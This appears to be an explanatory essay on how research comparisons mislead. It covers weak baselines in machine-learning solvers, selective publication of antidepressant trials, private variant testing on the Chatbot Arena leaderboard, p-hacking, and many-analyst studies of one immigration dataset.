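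Later work has been more favourable to machine learning. *FD-Bench* (2025) describes learned solvers that beat a standard solver run on a coarser grid, with speed-ups of several hundred times, and concludes that they may be able to replace it. Coarsening the grid answers the simplest objection, but a different standard method might work on a much coarser grid still. McGreivy and Hakim needed only a 7×7 grid to match the Fourier neural operator, although on a different test problem.

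Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, chose a suitable standard solver for each of three problems: flow through porous rock, a turbulent two-dimensional fluid, and air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. They did not count the computation used for training, which favours machine learning. On all three problems, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the standard solvers did better at high accuracy. For porous rock, the network's error levelled off at about 0.5% even with more data and a larger network, whereas a finer grid could keep reducing the standard solver's error.

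Hardware also affected the porous-rock result. The network needed more arithmetic than the standard solver to reach the same accuracy, but modern chips handle that kind of arithmetic well. It ran slightly faster than the standard solver on ordinary processors and about ten times faster again on a graphics processor, while the standard solver ran on a single processor core. The test is fair for someone with exactly this software and hardware, but it does not show how fast a standard solver written for graphics processors would be.

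Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, applied similar rules to software that decides where to put material in a part, for example to make it as stiff as possible. They reran eight methods on one workstation. For one of them, a generator of designs, the speed-up shrank step by step:

1. The published timings implied that it was 134 times faster than the standard program.
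2. With both released programs on the same machine, the factor was 78.6.
3. With a more efficient version of the same standard algorithm, it was 18.6.
4. When the standard program could stop as soon as its design was as good as the generator's, the factor was between 1.5 and 3.5.

The last step gives the standard program its best case, because Yang and Wang worked out the stopping point after the runs. A second method, which had been up to about ten times faster than its developers' own baseline, was slower than the improved baseline on all six test problems. Of the other six methods, two kept their advantage, one lost much of it, one fell behind, and two could not be compared. A large reported speed-up is therefore a reason to look closely at the baseline, but not proof that the baseline is weak.

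### Unequal tuning

Even a strong competing method makes a weak baseline if nobody sets it up properly. Most machine-learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers choose before training, such as how much the model changes at each step. Good settings can improve a score a lot, but finding them takes time, and researchers naturally spend more of it on their own method.

Suppose two methods are equally good, each scoring 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, across the settings someone might reasonably try. If a researcher tries fifty settings for the new method and keeps the best, it will score about 74.5. If she runs the old method once with ordinary settings, it will score about 70. If the gain comes from better settings rather than chance, anyone who repeats the experiment with the same settings will find the same gap of 4.5 points. The gap would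 disappear only if they tuned the old method too.

In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 ways reported results can mislead. They call tuning a baseline less than one's own method "baseline nerfing", and choosing a weak baseline "baseline hacking". They think nerfing can plausibly be accidental but hacking cannot. McGreivy and Hakim's findings suggest that hacking can be accidental too, because a researcher who doesn't know the alternatives can choose a weak baseline by mistake.

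A baseline can also be at a disadvantage when researchers run the finished models. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model's score from a majority vote over 32 attempts at each mathematics problem with GPT-4 Turbo's score without such voting. When Anthropic released Claude 3, it used GPT-4 as the baseline although the more powerful GPT-4 Turbo was available. Leech and colleagues note that human baselines can be weakened too, which also applies to comparisons of AI with human researchers.

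The catalogue describes what can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Yang and Wang cite two earlier checks that suggest the problem is not confined to physics. In one, researchers tried to reproduce 18 neural methods for recommending products and succeeded with seven, using reasonable effort. Simple methods often beat six of those seven. The other check used a corrected procedure and found that years of reported progress in measuring similarity between images and other data had been marginal.

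Leech and colleagues say that researchers should tune both methods by "a similar amount", but acknowledge that this is hard to define. Giving each method fifty tuning trials favours a method with two settings over one with ten, which needs a longer search. Giving each the same computing time favours whichever trains faster. Researchers can at least report how much tuning each method received, so that readers can judge the comparison.

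### When the best baseline is disputed or unavailable

Researchers accused of using a weak baseline can often reply that nobody agrees on the best one, and McGreivy and Hakim partly accept this. Even experienced specialists find it hard to predict which standard solver will be fastest on a given equation, and numerical analysts publish few direct comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim passed one article even though they could not tell whether the method that is usually best would have been fastest for real-time computer graphics.

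Antipsychotic doses are just as contentious, even in trials without a company sponsor. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that critics of CATIE, a large, publicly funded American trial, attributed olanzapine's relatively good results partly to its higher dose. Patients on olanzapine took about 20 mg a day, which doctors generally consider equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone took only about 113 mg.

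Researchers may also be unable to use the best comparison. The earliest trials comparing risperidone with other drugs probably took place before anyone had published the better dose range. Yang and Wang allowed for this by building their improved baselines only from techniques that were public before the method under test. They had to abandon some comparisons because a program or trained model was unavailable.

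These are good reasons not to blame a researcher, but they do not make a broad conclusion correct. Someone who has tested a method only against the solver in her laboratory can say that it is faster than that solver, which is useful to others who use the same one, but not yet that it is faster than standard methods in general. Honest mistakes also do not cancel out, because a researcher can accidentally choose a baseline that is worse than the best available but not one that is better.

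The defence is also much weaker for the equal-accuracy rule, which more of the articles broke. A researcher can run the solver she already has on a coarser grid without finding a new rival method or settling a scientific dispute. A reader can often spot a violation from the article alone by checking whether it reports the accuracy of both methods alongside their runtimes.

An inefficient baseline is harder to spot. When Yang and Wang reran the released code for the two methods they studied most closely, the speed-ups differed from the published ones by a factor of 1.74 at most. When they replaced the standard program with a more efficient one, the speed-ups fell by a factor of up to 20. To make that replacement, they had to know that a faster program was possible, build it, and confirm that it gave the same answers. A checker with only the paper and its code would also need to know the alternatives,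 or get help from someone who does.

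## Choosing which results to publish: antidepressant trials and a chatbot leaderboard

A trial with a fair comparison can still mislead doctors if its sponsor would not have published it had it failed. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect because they don't know which results are missing. Antidepressants are an exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had records of trials that never appeared in journals. A public ranking of chatbots is a partial exception, because researchers could count a company's unpublished entries but could not see their scores.

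### Matching the regulator's files to the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. The trial's protocol states in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data, including the primary outcome, the main result that decides whether the trial succeeded. The company later reports that result and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA or replace its primary outcome with a more favourable one, but it can do both when publishing in journals.

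Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked the journals against these files. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They searched databases and reference lists for an article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the drug company, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. They matched articles to trials by details such as the drug, doses, number of patients and principal investigator.

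Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team took the first comparison of drug and placebo in the results section as the article's main result. They called a trial questionable if, for example, it failed on its primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
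|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) reported a positive trial, whereas the FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so small size does not explain why they went unpublished.

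Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.31 across all trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. In the FDA's data, the published trials alone averaged 0.37. So leaving out the unpublished trials, which averaged 0.15, accounts for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the articles reported the published trials accounts for about 0.04.

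The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the failed trials or editors had rejected them. It also ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so some trials it counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles.

### How the biases accumulate

In 11 of the 14 published trials that the FDA had not judged positive, outcome reporting bias made a failure look like a success. Nine of these articles left out the primary result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one. Authors can also report a disappointing result accurately but describe it favourably, which researchers call *spin*. For instance, they might conclude that a drug was well tolerated and helped patients who had not been treated before, when it had failed in the trial as a whole.

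de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs and followed all 105 through each stage. Unlike the 2008 team, they counted a trial as published if it appeared only in an article that pooled several trials.

| Stage | Trials that look positive or unclear | Trials that look negative |
|---|---|---|
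| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 53 | 52 |
| After publication bias | 52 | 25 |
| After outcome reporting bias | 62 | 15 |
| After spin | 73 | 4 |

This table counts the FDA's "questionable" trials as negative. Of the remaining 15 negative trials, five had abstracts that claimed the treatment worked, and five had abstracts with milder spin, such as saying the treatment was at least numerically better than placebo. One article had no abstract, but its discussion mentioned a "trend for efficacy". Only four articles stated plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo in that trial. Those four were hard to find because other researchers cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones.

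A careful reader can catch spin by comparing the abstract with the results. The reader needs the protocol to catch a switched outcome, and a registry or the regulator's files to learn of an unpublished trial.

But the published trials as a group included suspiciously many positive results. If a drug has an effect of 0.41, a trial with 153 patients split evenly between drug and placebo will reach significance about 72% of the time. By the journals' own figures, about 37 of the 51 published trials should have been positive, but 48 were. This is a rough calculation, because the trials varied in size and design. It suggests that something is missing or altered but doesn't show what, and Turner and colleagues warn that no statistical test for selective reporting is known to be reliable.

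Selective publication also happens without commercial motives. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* looked at trials of psychotherapy for depression that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Of 55 grants that led to a trial, 13 produced no publication. The published comparisons with a control group gave an average effect of 0.52, which fell to 0.39 when the researchers added the unpublished results they obtained.

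### What the corrected figures still support

When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data for each of the 12 drugs, every drug still did better than placebo. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* later combined 522 published and unpublished trials with 116,477 patients and also found that every drug beat placebo, though mostly by a modest amount.

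Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, was more sceptical and asked whether the drugs' effectiveness was a myth built from a thousand trials. He pointed out that only about half of the trials in the FDA's files, 38 of 74, had reached significance. A modest effect tested in small trials would produce a similar result. With an effect size of 0.31 and about 148 patients, the median for these trials, statistical power is only 47%. If the drugs were useless, they would have significantly beaten placebo in only about two of the 74 trials.

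The benefit was therefore real, but the journals misled doctors about its size. Doctors need to know the size to weigh the benefit against side effects, and researchers who planned their next trial around 0.41 would make it too small. The corrected figures apply only to short-term treatment and don't show whether companies also reported side effects selectively.

### What changed for newer antidepressants

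*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared as positive in journals. Seven of the other 15 (47%) appeared with their disappointing results stated openly. The 2022 paper gives the equivalent figure for the older drugs as 11%, although the count in the 2008 paper gives 8%.

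Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, and five of those six tested one drug, vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in an article that pooled them. That article used a different method from the trials' primary analysis to account for patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. When the team pooled the same two trials using the FDA's figures, the benefit was small and not significant.

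Overall, the average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the inflation was half what it had been for the older drugs. The team found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

In a second analysis, the team included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The FDA's data and the journals then gave the same estimate, 0.33. But the FDA approves doses partly based on how well they did in these trials, so this analysis is itself selective. It raised the FDA-based estimate from 0.24 to 0.33 by removing less successful doses.

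Public registration of trials probably contributed to the improvement, since leading journals began to require it in 2005 and US law in 2007. De Vries and colleagues found that all the unpublished negative trials had finished before 2004, and that all 25 later trials were published, including nine negative ones. However, the law required registration for only 14 of those 25. The 2022 team thinks lawsuits and critical publicity about antidepressants might have caused much of the change anyway.

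### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website, started in 2023, where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. It gives each model *i* a strength π_i, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

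On the site's scale, a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests. By 2025 the ranking had become the standard public comparison of chatbots, and companies announced when they took first place.

Companies can also enter unreleased models under code names. The operators, formerly LMArena and now Arena, tell the company the score but publish it only if the model becomes public. LMArena reasonably justifies this rule by saying that people should be able to try any model on the list and check the result. But the rule also allows a company to test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. Tests of unreleased models are common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 of them, alongside more than 400 public models.

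For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 and searched it for private models. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of these private models, so they could not show how much Meta gained, or even that it released the model that scored highest. Many of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

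The ranked Llama 4 model also differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that it was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. The original score may have been accurate, but only for the customised version.

### The arithmetic of reporting the best of N

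Suppose a company enters *N* equally good variants. Each score is the true value plus a chance error with standard error *s*, and the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution. Any one variant's score is right on average, but the highest score is too high on average by c_N × *s*, where

c_N = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*, taken over all values of *x*.

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. The formula applies to any report of the best of several tries, including reports from an AI system that keeps its highest-scoring run.

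On the leaderboard, the rating of a model that wins about half of its *n* votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√*n* points. The operators require at least 1,000 votes before they list a model, and 1,000 votes give a standard error of about 11 points.

| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Points at 1,000 votes each | Points at 4,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
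| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 12 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, so testing 50 instead of 27 adds only about a quarter of a standard error. Collecting more votes per variant reduces the excess, because four times as many votes halve the standard error.

Shared errors also reduce the excess. For example, voters one month may happen to prefer long answers, which would raise the scores of all 27 variants together. An error that is the same for every variant doesn't change which one scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with a correlation of 0.5 the best of 27 is only 1.4 standard errors too high. The shared error is still in the published score, but it would have been there even if the company had tested only one variant.

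New votes on the released model gradually reduce the excess, because nobody selected the model for doing well in those votes. If the final score combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 new ones, about half of the excess remains. Discarding the old votes would remove all of it.

### The experiments and the operators' reply

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

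Arena replied that the identical copies' scores did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since with margins of about 20 points on each score, a gap of 17 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company that reports the better of two scores benefits from such chance gaps, so Arena did not answer the complaint about selection.

The dispute over the size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena replied that the gain depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,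 close to the 14 points given by the formula above.

For the best of twenty variants to score 50 points above their average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. At 1,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 11, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. Suppose 27 variants have true abilities with a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best score would then be about 45 points above the average, with about 36 of those points coming from a better model and only 9 from luck.

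Arena therefore has a good case that a large gain must come mostly from a better model, and it argues that helping companies find their best model is good. But "better" means better at winning votes on this site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different amounts of data from the site. The version trained on none of it won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on a set of difficult questions from the site. The version that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Arena objects that an AI model judged those comparisons on a fixed set of 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would judge them. The experiment still suggests that a model can improve on the site's questions without improving more generally.

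Even if the whole gain is real, a company that tests 27 variants has an advantage over one that tests a single model. Arena says any company could enter as many models as it liked, subject to capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that all companies may test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

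### Rule changes since 2025

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September, included that statement. It also said the site would mark the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model had enough new votes. Arena began using the label ten days later, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena had first proposed labelling only models from groups of more than ten tested in parallel, so the policy covers more models. But Arena had also promised to wait for 2,000 new votes, and the policy doesn't say how many are enough or whether the earlier votes stay in the score.

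Another change would help prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before its model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can run a new test.

Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. Visitors to the leaderboard can see that a score is preliminary, but not how many variants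 the company tested.

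## Choosing the analysis after seeing the data: the psychology papers of 2011 and after

A researcher with only one experiment can also choose which result to report, because a single dataset can be analysed in many ways. *Researcher degrees of freedom* are the defensible choices a researcher can make when designing a study and collecting and analysing data. Three psychologists introduced the term in a 2011 paper, in which they used such choices to produce the false result that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger.

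### The song that made listeners younger

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports two real experiments. In the first, 30 students listened to a children's song or an instrumental piece, and those who heard the children's song said they felt older (p = 0.033). In the second, 20 students listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or the same instrumental piece, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjusting for the father's age, the researchers found that those who heard the Beatles song were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = 0.040).

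A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, so the second result has to be a false positive. But the participants were real, the test was standard and the numbers were correct. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2014) published the data from both experiments, so anyone can redo the calculation.

The first write-up of the second experiment met the reporting standards of the time. Simmons and colleagues then printed a fuller version, which added the following:

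- There were 34 students. Some had heard the children's song, and the first version left that group out.
- The researchers analysed the data after about every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop.
- They had asked ten other questions, including how old the students felt, their mother's age, and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award.
- Without the adjustment for father's age, the averages were 20.3 and 21.2, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

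The first experiment used how old the students felt as its outcome. In the second, the Beatles listeners felt slightly older, but the difference was not significant. The two experiments seem to support each other only because their write-ups report different outcomes.

### Four choices and their false-positive rates

Trying analyses until one is statistically significant, and reporting that one, is now called *p-hacking*. To measure its impact, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect, usually with 20 observations per group. They counted how often at least one available analysis was significant at the 5% level. They tested four choices, all of which they had used in the song experiment.

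- **A second outcome.** The researcher measures two related outcomes, with a correlation of 0.5, and tests each of them and their average. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to 9.5%.
- **Adding subjects.** The researcher tests 20 people per group and, if the result isn't significant, adds ten more per group and tests again. The rate is 7.7%. It reaches 22% for someone who starts with ten per group and tests after every new pair up to 50.
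- **A covariate.** A covariate is another characteristic, here gender, that the analysis takes into account. The researcher tests the groups with and without adjusting for gender, and also tests whether the effect differs between men and women. The rate is 11.7%.
- **Dropping a condition.** The researcher runs low, medium and high versions of a treatment, then compares any two of them or tests for a trend across all three. The rate is 12.6%.

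A researcher who uses all four choices gets a false positive 60.7% of the time. If the choices acted independently, the combined rate would be about 36%. The actual rate is higher because the researcher can combine them, for example by testing the second outcome in women only, with the medium group left out. Multiplying the options gives 72 possible analyses of one experiment.

At that rate, a significant result provides very little evidence of a real effect. Even if a real effect always produced a significant result, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.607, or about 1.6. Three positive fertiliser trials picked from sixty have a similar likelihood ratio.

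Milder p-hacking may do less harm than the false-positive rate suggests, because it also makes real effects easier to detect. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives an example in which power rises from 20% to 40% and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 10%, so the likelihood ratio stays at 4. Power cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio must eventually fall if the false-positive rate keeps rising.

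Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated twelve kinds of p-hacking and found that some raise the false-positive rate much more than others. Switching between standard tests raised it only to about 7.5%, while choosing among ten unrelated outcomes raised it to about 40%. Larger samples gave little or no protection against most kinds of p-hacking. A larger sample does not raise the false-positive rate if the researcher fixes its size in advance, but some researchers have misunderstood this. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited their earlier paper to defend a small sample, on the grounds that a larger one might have produced a false positive.

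The share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers p-hack and how often they test real effects, so none of these figures is an estimate of it. In a survey of behavioural scientists that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, more than 60% admitted to reporting outcomes selectively. About 28% admitted to leaving experimental conditions out of their reports, and 38% to deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how the exclusion changed the results.

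Simmons and colleagues did not think most of these researchers were dishonest. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that researchers who discarded responses for being too fast set the cutoff at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or used some other rule. Any of these rules is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a significant result can easily believe that whichever rule produces one is right.

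### How one analysis can stand for many

In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that the same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one analysis. A p-value refers to other datasets that chance might have produced, so it also depends on how the researcher would have analyzed them.

Suppose a researcher tests a useless memory exercise on equal numbers of men and women. She sees from the average scores that the gap between those who did the exercise and those who did not is wider among women. She can think of a good reason for this, so she runs one test, on the women. If the gap had been wider among men, she would have tested the men. Her result is a false positive whenever either group would have given one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if she had tested both groups and reported the better result. If she had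 chosen the women before seeing the data, the probability would have been 5%.

Gelman and Loken write the data as *y*, the analysis choices as φ and the resulting test as *T*. The procedures they want to distinguish are:

- *T*(*y*; φ), in which the researcher fixes the choices in advance;
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which she runs one test but the data influence which one;
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)), in which she runs many tests and reports the best.

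They think the second procedure is common. Researchers accused of it tend to think they are being accused of the third, and reply truthfully that they ran only one test. But running only one test doesn't show that they followed the first procedure.

Not every choice of this kind raises the false-positive rate. Rubin (2017), writing on *the garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if its answers don't fit well with the rest. If she made that decision in a randomised experiment without knowing which participants were in which group, her false-positive rate would stay at about 5%, because the decision could not favour a difference between the groups.

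### The study of red and pink shirts

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy. They surveyed 100 women online and 24 students, and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman criticised the study in *Slate*, and Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test exactly this hypothesis, which followed from earlier research.

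Gelman and Loken accept that account and regret using the word "fishing" about such work. But they point out that the hypothesis still left many choices open. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a difference in either colour alone would also have fitted their theory. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. Another study in the same journal that year, on fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have used that comparison instead and correctly said that they were following the literature.

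The blogger grasshoppermouse (2015), in *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink*, objected that researchers often combine conditions, and that nobody had shown that Beall and Tracy tried several combinations of colours. Gelman and Loken's argument can hold even if Beall and Tracy tried only one, but it depends on a claim about what they would have done with other data, which is hard to prove. Gelman and Loken admit that this may seem unfair, but reply that anyone who relies on a p-value is already claiming that the analysis would have been the same with other data.

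The comparison with the voting study shows that other rules were available, but not that the data influenced either team's choice. Beall and Tracy's exclusions are more suspicious. They meant to include only women who were more than five days from the start of their period, but 9 of the 24 students did not meet this criterion. This could be carelessness, but it shows that they did not strictly apply a fixed rule.

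### What a judge can find out

A p-hacker has run the other analyses, so a complete record would include them. Anyone judging the song experiment from its full record would have seen the third group, the repeated tests and the p-value of 0.33.

A complete record of the memory study would contain one dataset and one test. The record would look the same if the researcher had always planned to test the women, but the false-positive rate would then be 5% instead of nearly twice that. A reader could tell the two cases apart only from something written before the data arrived, such as a preregistered plan.

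This is why Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, thought the American Statistical Association's call to disclose every analysis did not go far enough. Gelman, a member of the committee behind the statement, wanted it to say that readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data. Honest researchers may not know this, because they have seen only one dataset and each choice seemed obvious at the time.

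A judge who has the data can try the alternative analyses, and analysts sometimes do this systematically in a multiverse analysis. If the result holds under all the reasonable alternatives, it hardly matters which of them the researcher would have chosen. If it holds under only a few, the result is fragile, but the judge still doesn't know why the researcher chose the analysis they reported.

Anyone judging an analysis also has to think of the alternatives, which people seldom do unprompted. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, showed 48 people data analyses by an AI agent. Those who saw a single defensible analysis with an extreme result moved their beliefs further towards that result than those who saw several analyses. When asked what they would try next, few participants suggested a specific alternative.

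Repeating the study exactly, with new participants and the same analysis, is a good test for both problems, as it was for the lucky fertiliser trials. A looser repeat, which tests the same idea in a different way, is much less reliable because the researcher can choose the analysis again. Simmons and colleagues ran a looser repeat of this kind with their second song.

### Exploration and new data

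Strict rules about analysis could prevent discoveries, because scientists often learn what to look for by examining their data. Gelman and Loken say this of their own work, and they don't think preregistration can be a general solution. Gelman found differences between rich and poor voters in rich and poor American states only after looking at the data many times, and data from other elections then confirmed them.

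A good reason for choosing an analysis does not show that the researcher would have chosen it whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken discuss a study of men's arm circumference, social status and attitudes to redistributing wealth. Its main result was not significant in the American sample until the researchers removed two questions with unreliable answers. The questions concerned European-style market intervention, which may have sounded odd to Americans, so removing them may well have improved the measure. But the p-value is still too low if the researchers would have kept the questions had the result been significant with them.

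Researchers might also say that a paper should report what they found, even if different data would have led them to write a different paper. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this, but point out that these researchers can no longer claim that chance would produce their result less than 5% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues likewise want researchers to keep exploring, provided they either report the exploration in full or repeat the analysis that worked, unchanged, on new data. A full report includes every variable, every condition, and the results without any exclusions or covariates. It would not reveal analyses that nobody ran, but the list of variables would at least help a reviewer think of some.

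The psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues retested one of their own findings, that political extremists were more likely to see shades of grey as black or white. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), an edited version of Gelman and Loken's paper, describes the retest. The first result was large and statistically significant. The team then settled on the analysis before collecting a large new sample, which they calculated had a 99% chance of confirming the finding. The new p-value was 0.59. The calculation assumed the effect was as large as in the first study, so if selection had inflated that estimate, the true chance was much lower than 99%.

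Gelman and Loken suspected that arm circumference among students was partly a proxy for age. If so, new data would not help, because a second group of students would show the same pattern. Researchers in some fields, such as those who study wars or financial crises, cannot collect a new sample at all. Gelman and Loken recommend that they analyse all the relevant comparisons together, instead of picking out those that happen to be significant.

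## One immigration dataset analysed by human teams and by AI agents

Someone who reads a single paper can rarely tell what other researchers would have concluded from the same data. In a many-analyst study, many teams use the same dataset to answer the same question, so their conclusions can be compared. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example in which 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. In a similar study, human teams analysed a dataset on immigration and the welfare state, which AI agents have since analysed too.

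### What the human teams found

In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in several dozen countries whether the government should provide things such as jobs, housing and health care.

The hypothesis can be tested in many ways. A team could analyse one of six survey questions or combine them. It could measure immigration by *stock*, the share of the population born abroad, or by *flow*, the net rate at which people arrive. It also had to choose the countries, the survey years, the statistical model and the other characteristics to adjust for.

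The teams estimated 1,253 models in total. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, by Borjas and Breznau, reports that the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) drew 20 of the teams at random. On average, 58.5% of a team's models showed no significant effect, 22.1% showed a significant negative effect and 19.4% showed a significant positive one.

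Breznau and colleagues recorded the teams' decisions in detail but could explain very little of the spread in results. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that the factors Breznau and colleagues identified accounted for 2.6% of the variance, while 95.2% remained unexplained. The teams' conclusions were also only loosely related to their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in those conclusions.

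A spread like this does not show that anyone was biased. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from their integrity, which means letting only the evidence shape their conclusion. Teams that lacked either could have produced this spread, but so could able and honest teams that interpreted an ambiguous question differently.

### The dispute over the researchers' own views

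Before the researchers began, the organisers had asked them for their views on immigration policy. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used these answers to look for bias among 158 researchers in 71 teams. Teams of pro-immigration researchers tended to report more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones.

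The teams had also scored one another's methods. In their earlier working paper, Borjas and Breznau found that teams with strong views in either direction received lower scores, and that these low-rated models helped produce the gap. So other researchers could detect at least part of the problem from the methods.

But the gap may not be real. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers and traced the result to a coding error. The error had effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With those points restored, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The researchers' views may still have made a modest difference, since 71 teams are too few to rule that out.

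The teams' views on immigration also made no visible difference to their conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues divided the teams into thirds by these views. Two of the 24 anti-immigration teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, as did two of the 24 teams in the middle group.

### Opposing beliefs assigned to AI agents

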